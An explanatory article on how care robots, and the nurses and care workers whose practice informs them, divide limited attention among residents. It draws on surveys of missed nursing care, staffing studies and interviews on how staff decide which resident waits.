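# How a care robot should divide its attention among several residents or patients

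## What does it mean for a care robot to divide its attention?

A care robot is a machine that moves, speaks, carries, monitors or assists in a hospital or care home. It usually works for more people than it can serve at once, so some have to wait. For example, one afternoon in a care home lounge, a robot is talking with Joan, who has had no visitors this week. Peter, across the room, asks it for help getting to the toilet. Vera, who cannot speak since her stroke, should have had a drink an hour ago. If the robot stays with Joan, Peter may not reach the toilet in time and Vera gets thirstier. If it leaves her, Joan loses what may be her only conversation of the day.

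Nurses and care workers have to divide their attention among patients on every shift, and researchers have studied how they do it. Hardly anyone has studied how robots do it, so claims about robots rest mostly on research on staff, a few deployments and prototypes, and reasoning alone, which are not equally reliable.

### What attention covers

A care robot's attention is its time, presence, monitoring and response, to the extent that giving them to one person leaves less for others. The word doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. Presence is the scarcest of the four because the robot can't be in two places at once. Monitoring is less scarce, since fixed sensors can cover every bedroom simultaneously, although a camera on the robot covers only the room it is in. An AI assistant, meaning software without a body that ranks, schedules or answers requests for care, can talk with twenty residents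 at the same time, so its conversation is hardly scarce. But carers are scarce, and one has to come when the assistant raises an alert.

A claim on attention can start from a schedule, a request or a sensor. Vera's drink is scheduled, and Peter made a request. A sensor would start the claim if a camera detected Joan standing up without her walker. In interviews reported in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, older people wanted robots to handle both requests and needs detected by sensors. One participant imagined being bedridden and telling Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, to fetch a glass of water. Another, who lives in a nursing home, wanted it to notice a person getting up and ask about the forgotten walker. The participants were describing what they wanted, so their answers don't show whether Pepper can do these things.

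Each route favours some residents or needs over others. Requests favour residents who can speak, can reach a button and do not mind being a nuisance. Schedules favour needs that a planner foresaw. Sensors favour needs that leave a physical trace, such as a fall, and mostly miss loneliness. Vera cannot ask, so a robot that prioritises requests will attend to her last, even if nobody intended that.

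### What robots in use in 2026 can do about it

The conflict in the lounge shrinks when we ask what the robot could do about each claim on its attention. Most robots now in care settings do a single job, such as carrying samples, cleaning floors or interacting with people, and few work permanently in hospitals, according to *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026), a German research announcement from idw.

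Carrying things is the most established of these jobs. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes American hospitals using robots to take specimens to laboratories and move empty beds between floors. In Moscow, six robots in two hospitals made over 4,500 deliveries in three months, most of them for laboratories, according to the city's own count, reported in mskagency.ru's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026).

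Social robots that chat with residents and remind them to take their medicine have become a fixture in some facilities, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a New Hampshire pilot in which a wheeled robot prompts a man with dementia to eat lunch, drink water and exercise. That robot serves one household, so few people compete for its time. The article adds that humanoids remain far from useful in most homes and could hurt a frail person by falling. In Japanese care homes, humanoids are still experimental. The start-up donut robotics and the operator Charm Care began their experiment in July 2026, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

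Monitoring has spread mostly without robots. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that the American hospital group extended the alerts after a pilot with fewer reported falls. In the Chinese city of Hefei, sensors in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone raise an alert if no door has moved for 24 hours. Family members, community workers and community officials must then respond in three tiers, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026).

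None of these machines takes an adult to the toilet. Some research prototypes do more bodily care, but there are few of them. Of 49 studies that *Exploring fear in human-robot interaction* sorted by function, 16 concerned robots for company and 7 concerned robots that help with routines such as moving, medication and hygiene. Many people who would receive this care do not want robots to do more. Participants in *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* welcomed reminders and light chores but strongly opposed robots that feed or bathe people, and health professionals in the study warned of choking. Nursing assistants in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* also expect a limited role for robots, which would watch continuously, respond at once and offer only basic company.

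So the robot in the lounge can talk with Joan, stop, and come back, but it cannot take Peter to the toilet. It can call a carer, which takes seconds, and tell Peter that it has done so. It can perhaps bring Vera a cup, but staff must judge whether she can swallow safely after her stroke, and she may need someone to hold the cup. The robot therefore faces a fairly mild dilemma, whether to keep talking with Joan or go to the kitchen. The harder choice, between Peter and Vera, falls to a carer who now has two alerts on her phone, because detecting both needs does not provide a second carer. The order in which the alerts appear on her screen already affects how she divides her attention between the two residents.

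### Need and urgency

Comparing residents' claims on the robot's attention requires two quantities, need and urgency, that people conflate in everyday speech. Need is how much a person would lose, in health, comfort or dignity, without help. Urgency is how fast that loss grows while the person waits. If L(t) is a resident's loss after waiting t minutes, need is the value L would reach if no help came, and urgency is the current slope of L.

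Peter's curve is steep for ten minutes and then flattens, because by then he has had the accident and needs dry clothes and tactful help instead. Vera's curve rises slowly and keeps rising. Joan's is nearly flat today, and nobody knows its height. A sensible rule takes both slope and height into account. A robot that compared only slopes would keep choosing people like Peter and would not reach Vera until her slope turned steep, when she would already be dehydrated. A robot that compared only heights might leave Peter waiting while it fetched the water.

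Philosophers of medicine separate severity from urgency in much the same way. Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023), in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady*, point out that the nerve disease ALS is very severe without being urgent, while a hypothermic finger may need treatment at once without being a severe condition. They define urgency narrowly, as a short window in which to prevent irreversible deterioration or save a bodily function. A care home needs a wider definition, since twenty minutes in wet clothes may cause no lasting injury but still matters a great deal to the resident. The Norwegian principles in *Needs assessment in long-term care* are similarly broad about severity, counting loss of coping and mental distress as well as the risk of death. They also let urgency raise severity, which is workable for allocating a service over months, but a robot deciding from one minute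 to the next needs to keep the two separate.

Urgency is also different from a place in the queue. *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery* uses "urgency" to mean how pressing the condition is and "priority" to mean a score that rises as the patient waits. A robot's priority rule is what determines whom it serves next, and urgency is only one factor the rule might include.

Solberg and colleagues also describe need as a three-part relation, in which a person needs an intervention to gain a benefit. Peter therefore has a large need for a carer but a small need for the robot, which can only call for help and perhaps reassure him. A robot that always went to whoever was worst off would spend its day beside the sickest resident, offering comfort at best, while others went without things it could have fetched.

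How badly off someone is and how much help would achieve can't always be combined into one number. In *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, Herlitz (2016) treats health need as a function of health shortfall and capacity to benefit. Anna has a spinal injury that treatment would cure completely (shortfall 20, capacity to benefit 20). Ben has severe schizophrenia that treatment would ease only a little (shortfall 50, capacity to benefit 5). Suppose the best available formula rates their needs as exactly equal. Charles has the same injury as Anna plus a bruised shoulder, which raises his shortfall to 20.00001, so his need is greater than hers. If Anna's need equals Ben's, Charles's need must also be greater than Ben's, just because of the bruise. Herlitz finds that hard to believe, and concludes that for some pairs of people it is neither true that one has the greater need nor true that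 their needs are equal.

Perhaps the needs were never quite equal and we are just bad at measuring them, but this makes little practical difference for a robot, because a sorting program returns an order either way. Herlitz lists three responses to the indeterminacy: add further principles, impose a determinate answer, or leave it to a decision maker. He finds serious shortcomings in all three. Builders who program a robot to rank residents by a single score are imposing a determinate answer, and they may not have noticed the other options.

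### From a tacit choice to a written one

Health care has long rationed scarce care in two ways, explicitly and implicitly. Explicit rationing follows a stated rule that others can inspect. *Rationing of nursing care* (Moradi, Adib-Hajbaghery and colleagues, 2023), a review of 33 articles on the concept, gives the distribution of transplant organs as an example. Implicit rationing happens when resources run short and staff decide, without a stated rule, whose necessary care to delay or drop. The review illustrates this with an invented nurse, Ms Akbari, who has five surgical patients. She first prepares three of them for the operating theatre. Then a patient elsewhere on the ward loses consciousness and a colleague needs her help. She delays a dressing until the end of the shift and drops the discharge teaching. Nobody told her to ration care, and her employer still expects her to complete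 every task.

In *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing in Australian Long‐Term Aged Care*, Wang, Bail and Traynor (2026) argue that rationing of this kind governs the order and completeness of care as well as what is left out. They drew on interviews with 26 aged-care staff and focus groups with 18 more. One nurse described serving a resident's meal in a hurry so that she could answer another resident's call bell, knowing that the first had not eaten properly, though a task log would show both jobs as done. The umbrella term for care that staff delay, cut short or omit is unfinished care, and it is common enough to have its own research literature. *Rationing of nursing care in Internal Medicine Departments* argues that once demand exceeds a nurse's time, rationing the time amounts to rationing the care. The same is true for a robot to the extent that its work is care.

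Ms Akbari could manage without a rule, but a program needs one because it has to do something when two tasks conflict, and whoever writes it decides what it does. Even ordinary engineering rules ration the robot's attention among residents. "Serve requests in order of arrival" keeps Vera out of the queue altogether. "Go to the nearest task first", which saves battery, makes the resident at the end of the corridor wait. "Finish the current task before starting another" makes Peter wait for Joan. None of these rules mentions a resident, and a programmer could write all of them without thinking about fairness.

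A German project by the robot maker Pi4_robotics, the research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the Charité hospital in Berlin is adapting a prototype service robot to check and restock gloves, dressings and disinfectant on wards. Task-planning software is meant to schedule these jobs, and the robot is meant to inform and entertain patients in its free time. Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* mentions reading stories aloud and offering crosswords. According to idw, the robot combines these roles because single-purpose robots stand idle too often to pay for themselves. This arrangement also sets a priority, since the robot keeps patients company only when it has no supply work to do. That may well be the right priority, because logistics takes about 15 percent of nurses' working time and the robot could free some of that time for patients.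 But it is still a choice, and it means that a lonely patient on a busy ward will get the robot last.

Writing the choice down counts as explicit rationing only if others can inspect the rule. Code that only the manufacturer can read doesn't meet that condition. If the planner is a learned model, there may be no line of code that states the order, and an inspector would have to infer it from what the robot does. Wang and colleagues fault implicit rationing for being unstandardised and often invisible to the people it affects, but they grant that it permits flexible decisions fitted to the situation. For example, a nurse who knows that Peter always asks twenty minutes early will wait, whereas a robot following a fixed rule will do so only if someone included that exception. The case for programming the choice well is that the robot will follow some rule anyway, and staff and residents can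 challenge a rule they can see.

### Why an organ list is a poor model

The best-known explicit rules for rationing in medicine cover organs and, since the COVID-19 pandemic, ventilators. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* discusses ventilator triage alongside the way nurses divide time and attention among patients, often without a formal framework. The decisions themselves also differ, so rules made for organs and ventilators may not suit the division of attention. A transplant decision is rare and very large, and a surgeon cannot pass the organ on to the next patient a week later. Doctors can withdraw a ventilator, but the patient will probably die as a result. Decisions this large justify a committee and a written record.

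A robot on a ward makes dozens of choices a day, and most affect anyone by only a few minutes. No committee could review them all. *How Physicians in Japan Consider Patients' Social Backgrounds* describes doctors' bedside decisions, including how much time to give each patient, as "small but cumulative". For a robot, the important word is "cumulative". Suppose, hypothetically, that a nearest-first rule makes the resident at the end of the corridor wait three extra minutes on each of ten calls a day. No single wait would prompt a complaint, but over a week she would wait three and a half hours longer than her neighbours. Nurses' habits vary from person to person and shift to shift, which spreads some of the longer waits among residents, whereas a robot with a fixed rule makes the same resident wait longer every time.

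Because the amounts of time are small, a robot can make up some of what it takes from a resident. If Joan loses ten minutes today, she can have twenty tomorrow, as long as the system records who waited. This works only for some kinds of care. Wang and colleagues note that the acceptable delay for medication or help with toileting may be a matter of minutes, while less time-bound care can wait until a later shift or another day. A care worker in their study did not count a postponed task as missed, because she worked five days a week and did it the next day.

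That is reasonable as long as the conversation does happen the next day. But Joan's conversation is the least urgent claim on the robot's attention in the lounge this afternoon, and it probably will be tomorrow too. The robot could break off every day for somebody like Peter, with a good reason each time, and Joan would still not have had her talk by the end of the month.

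## What care is left undone when nurses run short of time?

When nurses and care workers run short of time, they often drop care like Joan's conversation first. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires asking staff what they left undone. Researchers have hardly ever checked those answers against what happened on the ward.

### How researchers measure unfinished care

The main questionnaire for nursing homes is BERNCA-NH, a version of the Basel Extent of Rationing of Nursing Care, which Schubert and colleagues developed in 2007 for hospital nurses. Norman and Sjetne (2019) describe it in *Adaptation, modification, and psychometric assessment of a Norwegian version*. The introduction limits the questionnaire to necessary and usual care that staff could not perform, or only partly performed, because of lack of time or high workload, so a bath that a resident refused doesn't count. Each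 of the 19 items completes the question "How often in your last 7 working days did it happen that". The eighth item, for example, is that the respondent could not have a conversation with a resident or the resident's family. The possible answers are never, seldom, sometimes and often, and for some items the respondent can also answer that the activity was not necessary.

In the Swiss original, the 19 items form four subscales. Five items cover activities of daily living, such as skin care and oral hygiene. Eight cover caring, rehabilitation and monitoring, which includes emotional support and toileting. Documentation and social care have three items each. Researchers score the answers, usually from 1 for "never" to 4 for "often", and average them. The survey doesn't count events, so "seldom" may mean one missed wash to one worker and three to another. Only two items deal directly with waiting: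 keeping a resident waiting after she has rung, and leaving a resident in urine or stool for more than 30 minutes.

Norman and Sjetne sorted the items into four groups for Norway, largely by whether the task can wait. Staff can postpone "routine care", such as washing or help with drinking, or hand it to a colleague. "When required" care, such as help to the toilet, is left undone unless someone does it promptly. The other two groups are psychosocial care and documentation. Peter needs "when required" care, Vera's drink is routine care, and Joan's conversation is psychosocial care.

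Hospital researchers more often use the MISSCARE survey, in which nurses report how often all the staff on their unit, including themselves, miss each of 24 tasks. Many items include a standard, such as turning the patient every two hours or answering a call light within five minutes. In a third questionnaire, from the RN4CAST study of nurses in 12 European countries, respondents tick which of 13 necessary tasks they left undone on their most recent shift. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care* (Griffiths, Recio-Saucedo and colleagues, 2018) compared results from all these instruments.

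The alternative to questionnaires is direct observation, in which someone on the ward notes what care patients need and what they get. Norman and Sjetne call this the gold standard, but they knew of no study that had checked the accuracy of questionnaire answers against it. None of the 18 hospital studies that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed used objective records either, such as records of completed vital signs checks. Records would be an imperfect substitute for observation, because documentation is one of the tasks that staff skip.

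### How common it is, and why the figures disagree

In the RN4CAST surveys that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed, 75% of nurses in England, 93% in Germany and 88% across all 12 countries had left something undone on their last shift. In Kuwait, where researchers used a different questionnaire, the figure was 55%. Among Swiss hospital nurses, 98% had omitted at least one item on the BERNCA questionnaire in seven days. These are percentages of nurses who left anything undone, not of care that patients missed.

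Figures for single tasks are lower. *Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings* (Sarpong, Gent and colleagues, 2026) pooled hospital studies covering about 140,000 nurses. It estimated that the prevalence of missed care ranged from 10.5% for vital signs to 46% for helping patients walk. Chance explains less than 1% of the variation between the studies, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular hospital.

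Fewer studies cover nursing homes, and their results vary just as widely. In Norway, Norman and Sjetne surveyed 931 care workers in 66 homes in late 2017, and 75% said that in the past week they had been unable, even if seldom, to give emotional support. *Prevalence, type, and reasons for missed nursing care in municipality health care* (Andersson, Josse Eklund and colleagues, 2022) reports a figure of 66% among 359 nursing home staff in Sweden, surveyed in the winter of 2019–20. *Translation, cultural adaptation, and psychometric testing of the measure for unfinished care* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% among 251 nursing assistants in 11 Chinese homes, surveyed in 2024 and 2025. In Switzerland, *Increasing implicit rationing of care in nursing homes* (Renner, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2022) found that rationing rose between 2013 and 2018, including the rationing of help with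 daily living.

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from their questions, including the period they cover. *Nurses' and older patients' perspectives on missed nursing care* (2025) cites research in which nurses left care undone on about 45% of shifts. If every nurse did so on 45% of her shifts, and each shift were independent of the others, 45% of nurses would report an omission on their last shift, but 98% would report at least one over their last seven (1 − 0.55⁷). Longer lists of tasks also raise the figure. MISSCARE's wording can too, because several colleagues may report the same omission.

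The cut-off for counting care as missed matters at least as much. In *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (2025), a South Korean study, 64% of the nurses who gave an applicable answer said that staff at least "occasionally" missed turning patients every two hours. The figure falls to 20% if only "frequently" and "always" are counted.

Differences between respondents are harder to account for. Only 37% of the Norwegian staff and about 20% of the Swedish staff responded, and workers with strong feelings about staffing may have been more willing to take part. The very low Chinese figures may be partly real, because nearly half of those assistants worked continuous 24-hour shifts, which gave them longer to catch up on a task. But the researchers recruited through the homes' administrators and explained the questionnaire in person, which might have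 made assistants hesitate to admit omissions. The survey does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

### Which tasks go first

The order of the tasks varies less than the percentages do. The table adds together the "sometimes" and "often" answers from the three nursing home surveys.

| Staff who sometimes or often could not… | Norway, Norman and Sjetne | Sweden, Andersson and colleagues | China, Xu and colleagues |
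|---|---|---|---|
| provide an activity for an individual resident | 63% | 56% | 10% |
| answer a bell without keeping the resident waiting | 48% | 33% | under 1% |
| give emotional support | 45% | 34% | 10% |
| document care | 42% | 34% | 9% |
| have a necessary conversation | 28% | 46% | 14% |
| help with eating | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| move or reposition a resident | 23% | 13% | 2% |
| give prescribed medication | 17% | 5% | 0% |
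| clean a resident within 30 minutes of soiling | 15% | 14% | 1% |

The wording differs a little between countries, with the conversation item covering residents' families in Norway and China but not in Sweden. Even so, company and paperwork are left undone more often than food, medication and hygiene in both Nordic surveys, and mostly in the Chinese one. The clearest difference is in answering bells, where Norwegian staff often keep residents waiting and the Chinese assistants say they almost never do.

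Even the protected tasks are sometimes left undone. About one in seven Norwegian care workers had sometimes or often left a resident in urine or stool for more than half an hour. Peter asked for help to the toilet, which 22% had sometimes or often failed to give when a resident needed it.

Keeping patients company is also among the first things hospital nurses skip when they run short of time. Griffiths and colleagues found that nurses in the RN4CAST studies most often left comforting or talking with patients undone, and emotional support was the most often missed in the Swiss BERNCA study. Nurses reported missing planning and communication more often than clinical care. But bodily care can be skipped early too. In MISSCARE studies, nurses most often missed helping patients walk, followed by mouth care.

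Mobilisation seems to rank high among tasks left undone in hospitals and low in nursing homes, but the survey items describe different work. The MISSCARE item covers walking with the patient three times a day or as documented, whereas the nursing home item covers moving or repositioning residents with limited mobility. A Norwegian item about giving patients enough time to do things for themselves matches the hospital result more closely, and 54% of staff sometimes or often could not do this. Doing up a resident's buttons is quicker than waiting for her to do it, but she may lose the ability over the months.

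Norman and Sjetne suggest that staff leave psychosocial care and documentation unfinished because colleagues don't easily notice and nothing happens to the patient immediately. This fits the distinction between need and urgency, since staff put care whose absence soon does visible harm ahead of care whose absence does harm slowly or out of sight. Griffiths and colleagues think there may be sound clinical reasons for this order when staff are short, though they also mention a less flattering possibility, deference to medicine. Residents might choose differently, because Norman and Sjetne cite research showing that nursing home patients tend to find activities that meet psychological and social needs meaningful, while care workers tend to think that keeping up physical abilities matters more.

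Residents also get company only when there is time left over. In interviews before the Norwegian survey, care workers said they could rarely plan social activities because they never knew whether there would be time.

The care that is most often left undone varies from place to place. In *Nursing students' perspectives on implicit rationing of nursing care*, Arslan Yürümezoğlu, Bruschini and Schubert (2026) compared how often students on placement, mostly in hospitals, left care undone, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). The 81 Swiss students most often dropped emotional support (1.83) and mobilisation (1.74). The 205 Turkish students most often dropped sponge baths (1.63), and emotional support ranked fifteenth of 23 tasks (1.15). The contrast may not hold for qualified nurses, because the study covered only students and fewer than three in ten of those eligible took part.

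*Professional, social, and demographic correlates of nursing care rationing* (Kowalczuk, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 610 nurses at three hospitals, one each in Slovakia, Poland and the Czech Republic. The Slovak nurses most often rationed talking with patients or families, which is the familiar pattern. In the Czech hospital, giving medication on time had the highest rationing score (1.78), followed by monitoring immobilised patients (1.77). All 32 Czech scores lie between 1.26 and 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the ranking rests on small differences. The Czech result is still evidence against assuming that staff everywhere protect medication and monitoring.

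### Staffing

Fourteen of the 18 studies that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed found significantly more missed care where nurse staffing was lower. In the largest study, of 31,627 nurses in 488 European hospitals, the odds of leaving care undone were 26% higher for nurses with more than 11.5 patients than for those with six or fewer. An English study found a much bigger difference, with 66% lower odds on the best-staffed wards than on the worst-staffed. Griffiths and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to 75% of nurses missing some care on the best-staffed wards, compared with 89% on the worst-staffed. They conclude that low staffing cannot explain most missed care.

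All 18 studies were cross-sectional: they measured staffing and missed care at the same time, so neither clearly came first. Wards with fewer nurses may also have worse managers or sicker patients. In Switzerland, after adjustment for other factors, missed care was no longer linked to the number of patients per nurse, but it was still linked to how adequate nurses felt staffing was. A nurse who feels overstretched may rate staffing as worse and also report more missed care. Patients' reports give weaker support. Among 729 patients in two American hospitals, nursing hours correlated weakly with timely care and did not correlate with missed care overall.

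Griffiths and colleagues found little evidence that support workers reduce missed nursing care, except in one study where there were fewer than four patients per support worker. A care robot would also be a kind of extra assistant, so buying one may not free enough time for nurses to do the tasks they leave undone. This evidence is indirect, since none of the studies involved robots.

Renner and colleagues report that staffing resources in Swiss nursing homes, including the mix of skills and grades, declined between 2013 and 2018 while rationing of care rose. The decline in staffing may have contributed to the rise in rationing, but other things changed in the homes over those years too. Swedish staff gave Andersson and colleagues more specific reasons: schedules left no time for unexpected alarms, they had to cover for inexperienced colleagues, and there were too few computers to document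 care.

Serving several people at once may itself lead to missed care. Andersson and colleagues also surveyed home care, where a worker visits one older person at a time. Nursing home staff scored higher for missed monitoring (2.14 against 1.66, on a scale from 1 to 4) and missed emotional support (2.12 against 1.90), though home care staff did worse on care plans. The researchers suggest that staff who share a unit may forget a task in an emergency or expect a colleague to do it. Nursing home residents also have more complex needs, which could explain some of the gap.

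### Falls, infections and deaths

How unfinished care is distributed matters much more if it harms patients. Recio-Saucedo, Dall'Ora and colleagues, in *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies, two of them in nursing homes. One study in eight Swiss hospitals linked rationing of care to patient falls, with an odds ratio of 2.8, where 1 means no link. Another, in 35 Swiss hospitals, linked it to bloodstream infections (3.0) and pneumonia (2.7), but not to pressure ulcers or urinary tract infections. In both studies, nurses estimated the harm as well as reporting the missed care. A nurse who remembers a patient falling may also remember more of the care she missed that week.

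Results conflict for deaths, which can be counted without relying on anybody's memory. One Swiss study found 51% higher odds of death at the highest level of rationing, but an Italian study and a large American one found no association. A badly run hospital may produce both unfinished care and poor outcomes without one causing the other, so it matters whether a study adjusts for the quality of the work environment. After an American study of heart failure readmissions did so, only missed treatments and procedures still predicted readmission within 30 days.

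The nursing home evidence has similar problems. In 155 Swiss homes, care workers who reported less rationing also rated the quality of care higher, but both measures came from the same workers' opinions. In 63 American homes, urinary tract infections were more common where nurses left several tasks undone, including adequate surveillance of residents and comforting or talking with them. Poor surveillance could plausibly let an infection develop. A missed conversation is a less plausible cause, unless the nurse would have noticed early signs during it. More likely, missed conversations are a sign that staff are short of time for everything.

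Evidence on single tasks comes closer than the surveys to showing that unfinished care causes harm. Sarpong and colleagues describe a study in which Munro and Baker introduced better mouth care in American hospitals and reported less hospital-acquired pneumonia afterwards. The study had no control group, but the researchers changed the care themselves and then observed what followed, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. It is reasonable to believe that some unfinished care causes harm, since much of the care left undone is meant to prevent it. The surveys don't show how much harm results, so a home can't use them to work out how many falls it would avoid by finishing more tasks.

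### Whose care goes missing

These questionnaires record which tasks staff missed but rarely which residents went without, and this is their biggest gap as a guide to dividing attention among residents. Imagine a home with 20 residents where staff miss 20 conversations in a week. If each resident misses one, most will barely notice, but if two residents miss ten each, those two may have talked to almost nobody. Staff could answer "sometimes" in both cases, and the home would get the same score. A home that used the questionnaire to check a robot would also be unable to tell whether the missed care was spread evenly or fell on a few residents.

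One BERNCA-NH item concerns monitoring confused or cognitively impaired residents. In the Chinese survey, staff left this undone more than any other task, with 16% saying "sometimes" or "often". But the Swedish and Norwegian versions combine it with the use of restraints and sedatives, and Norman and Sjetne left it out of their subscales partly for that reason. *Exploring the Views of Care Workers and Residents in a Swiss Nursing Home* (2018) describes cognitively impaired and socially isolated residents as more vulnerable to rationing. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much more care they lose than other residents.

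Patients' own reports could show whose care staff missed, and MISSCARE has a version for patients, but only three of the 45 studies in the review by Sarpong and colleagues included such reports. A patient survey also leaves out people who cannot complete it. In a nursing home, that would include many residents with dementia, and perhaps Vera.

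## How do staff decide which resident waits?

Questionnaires don't show which residents go without care, but staff can explain whom they go to first and why. Researchers asked them in two recent studies, one in Australia and one in Finland. Neither team observed staff at work, so the staff may have made their shifts sound more orderly than they were, or made themselves look better.

### From the first bell to the end of the shift

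In the Australian study, Wang and colleagues interviewed nine registered nurses, nine nurse managers and eight personal care workers, and used their answers to work out the sequence of decisions a worker makes on a busy shift.

Staff first weigh scheduled tasks, such as morning washes and the medication round, against whatever comes up. They give urgent care immediately. Most participants said that when several bells ring, they speak to each resident before deciding whom to help first. One care worker answers the bells in the order they ring.

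She then tries to delegate the rest, or postpones it if no colleague is free. She reorders her list whenever something changes. One nurse was giving out medication when a resident asked for a cushion. All the care workers were busy, so she promised to bring it after the round. Before she finished, she met a care worker who had just become free and who took the cushion instead. Delegation can also fail, and a member of one focus group said that you sometimes discover at the end of a shift that a task you handed over was never done.

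If the workload stays too high, the worker drops the lowest-priority tasks left. The next shift may do them, or they may not get done at all. Staff usually drop care only after trying to rearrange or delegate it, but on very short-staffed days a clinical manager may decide at the start of the shift which care to skip.

A resident can also keep her turn but get less care. On busy shifts, one care worker gives a wash instead of a shower to a resident who needs two people to help her shower. A nurse pointed out that staff may rush an urgent task but do a less urgent one thoroughly later, when they have time.

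Staff make most of these decisions by intuition. They ask themselves what will happen if they leave a task, including what will happen to themselves. One nurse manager listed the risk to the resident, then the risk of annoying colleagues, then the risk that her own manager would shout at her or dismiss her. Staff also weigh listening to residents against finishing their tasks, and some try to do both by chatting while they give out medication.

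Wang and colleagues showed a draft of this account to 18 staff at two more homes, who suggested no changes. This provides less support than it might seem to, because the homes' managers helped choose the participants, and people who are shown a draft may find it easier to add examples than to dispute it. Also, all eight care workers in the first round came from one home, although care workers provide most of the care in Australian homes.

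### What Finnish nurses don't tell their managers

*Prioritization decision-making of care in nursing homes* (Hackman, Häggman-Laitila and Hult, 2024) is based on interviews with 23 nurses, 15 of them practical nurses, who have a vocational qualification. The researchers recruited them anonymously through social media rather than through their employers, which may have made it easier for them to be frank.

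Some of the nurses' reasons concerned the residents' interests. They followed care plans, tried to prevent harm, and imagined how it would feel to sit in a wet pad. Other reasons concerned efficiency. Nurses went first to residents who could walk or needed little help, and left the complex ones until last, so that they could quickly finish with as many people as possible. Some worked room by room in the same order all day. One nurse changed soiled pads promptly because the job might be bigger in an hour, and this also served the resident's interest.

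The remaining reasons concerned the nurses themselves. They went early to residents who might complain, and they favoured tasks that colleagues would notice. One nurse said that doing visible tasks means "you always protect your own back".

None of the nurses' workplaces had an agreed procedure for deciding who waits. When staff were short, some teams had unspoken agreements to leave residents in bed and drop social activities, and one nurse was certain her manager didn't know. New employees soon learned to keep quiet too. The nurses blamed their colleagues' attitudes for much of the need to prioritise, and Hackman and colleagues wonder whether the nurses were judging their own conduct realistically. The self-protective habits may therefore be more common than the nurses admitted.

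### Eight working rules

The two studies yield eight rules of thumb, which staff combine as they go. The last column of the table gives the strongest argument for each rule, but most of this reasoning was not tested in either study.

| Working rule | Where staff described it | Whom it favours | Who waits | What can be said for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk first | Both countries | Residents who may fall, deteriorate or develop pressure injuries | Residents whose harm is slow, such as lonely ones | It prevents the harm that is hardest to undo |
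| Most persistent voice first | Australia | Residents who can keep asking | Residents who cannot speak or dislike asking | Persistence can be a sign of real distress, and a quick answer ends the interruptions |
| Likely complainers first | Both countries | Residents who complain or whose families do | Residents without visitors | Relatives may notice needs that staff have missed |
| Quick residents first, complex ones last | Finland | Residents who walk or need little help | Residents who need a lot of time or two staff | More residents get help early |
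| Nearest first | Australia | Residents close to where staff are working | Residents at the far end of a large building | Less walking leaves more time for care |
| Visible or reportable tasks first | Both countries | Residents whose needs show up in records or to colleagues | Residents who need company or patience | Some reportable events, such as falls, are serious |
| Fixed room order | Finland | Residents in the first rooms | Residents in the last rooms | It is predictable and leaves little room for favouritism |
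| First come, first served | Australia (one care worker) | Residents who ring early | Residents who cannot ring, or whose urgent need arises later | It treats everyone who rings alike |

There is little evidence that staff help the nearest resident first. An Australian nurse manager said that in large homes staff rely on whatever resources are close at hand, but the claim that this benefits the nearest residents is an inference from that remark.

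"Quick residents first" shortens the average wait. Suppose three residents need 5, 10 and 30 minutes of help to get up. If a carer takes them in that order, they wait 0, 5 and 15 minutes, an average of just under 7. In the reverse order they wait 0, 30 and 40 minutes, an average of just over 23. But if the carer has to leave for an emergency after 15 minutes, the third resident stays in bed. A Finnish nurse described this happening to residents who need more time or several nurses. In any fixed order, the last resident bears the risk of every interruption earlier in the shift, and with "quick residents first" that resident is usually among the most disabled.

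Two of the rules favour people who make a fuss. One Australian nurse manager said that "the squeakiest gets the most care", even if that resident's needs are fairly low. Staff give in partly to protect the rest of their schedule. They also respond to demanding relatives to keep complaints from reaching management or the regulator. Easy-going residents lose out. When several people need help at once, some insist on getting up immediately and others offer to have breakfast in bed, and staff naturally accept. This is harmless if a resident who offers really doesn't mind, but it's unfair if she waits only because nobody else ever offers.

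Complaining does not work everywhere. Hackman and colleagues contrast their finding with research in acute care, where patients with strong opinions or judgmental attitudes may get lower priority. One possible reason is that hospital patients soon go home, whereas nursing home staff see the same residents and families month after month.

Official measures can distort priorities in a similar way. Australian staff said that when their organisation concentrated on reportable figures, such as falls, physical restraint and unplanned weight loss, they sometimes put related tasks first. One nurse said the pressure also encouraged people to manipulate records. In *How nurses and their work environment affect patient experiences* (Kieft, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2014), Dutch nurses likewise thought that accountability targets got in the way of good care. A home should count falls and weight loss,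 but these figures don't measure whether Joan misses her conversation.

### Who gets the minutes

If staff follow these rules, the time each resident gets should reflect them. Two Nordic studies measured that time by having staff record their work.

Staff in 35 homes in Trondheim, Norway, logged their face-to-face time with 1,204 residents in 2004. *Variations in levels of care between nursing home patients* (Døhl, Garåsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that residents received an average of 14.8 hours a week. Physical dependency mattered most. For the average resident, one more point on a five-point scale of disability in daily activities, such as dressing and eating, meant 27% more time. *Determinants of received care time among Finnish home care clients* (Pesonen, Väisänen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among 1,538 residents of assisted living facilities in 2021. They received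 an average of 117 minutes of care a day, including work done on their behalf, such as documentation. Each extra point on a scale of physical dependency from 0 to 6 added about nine minutes.

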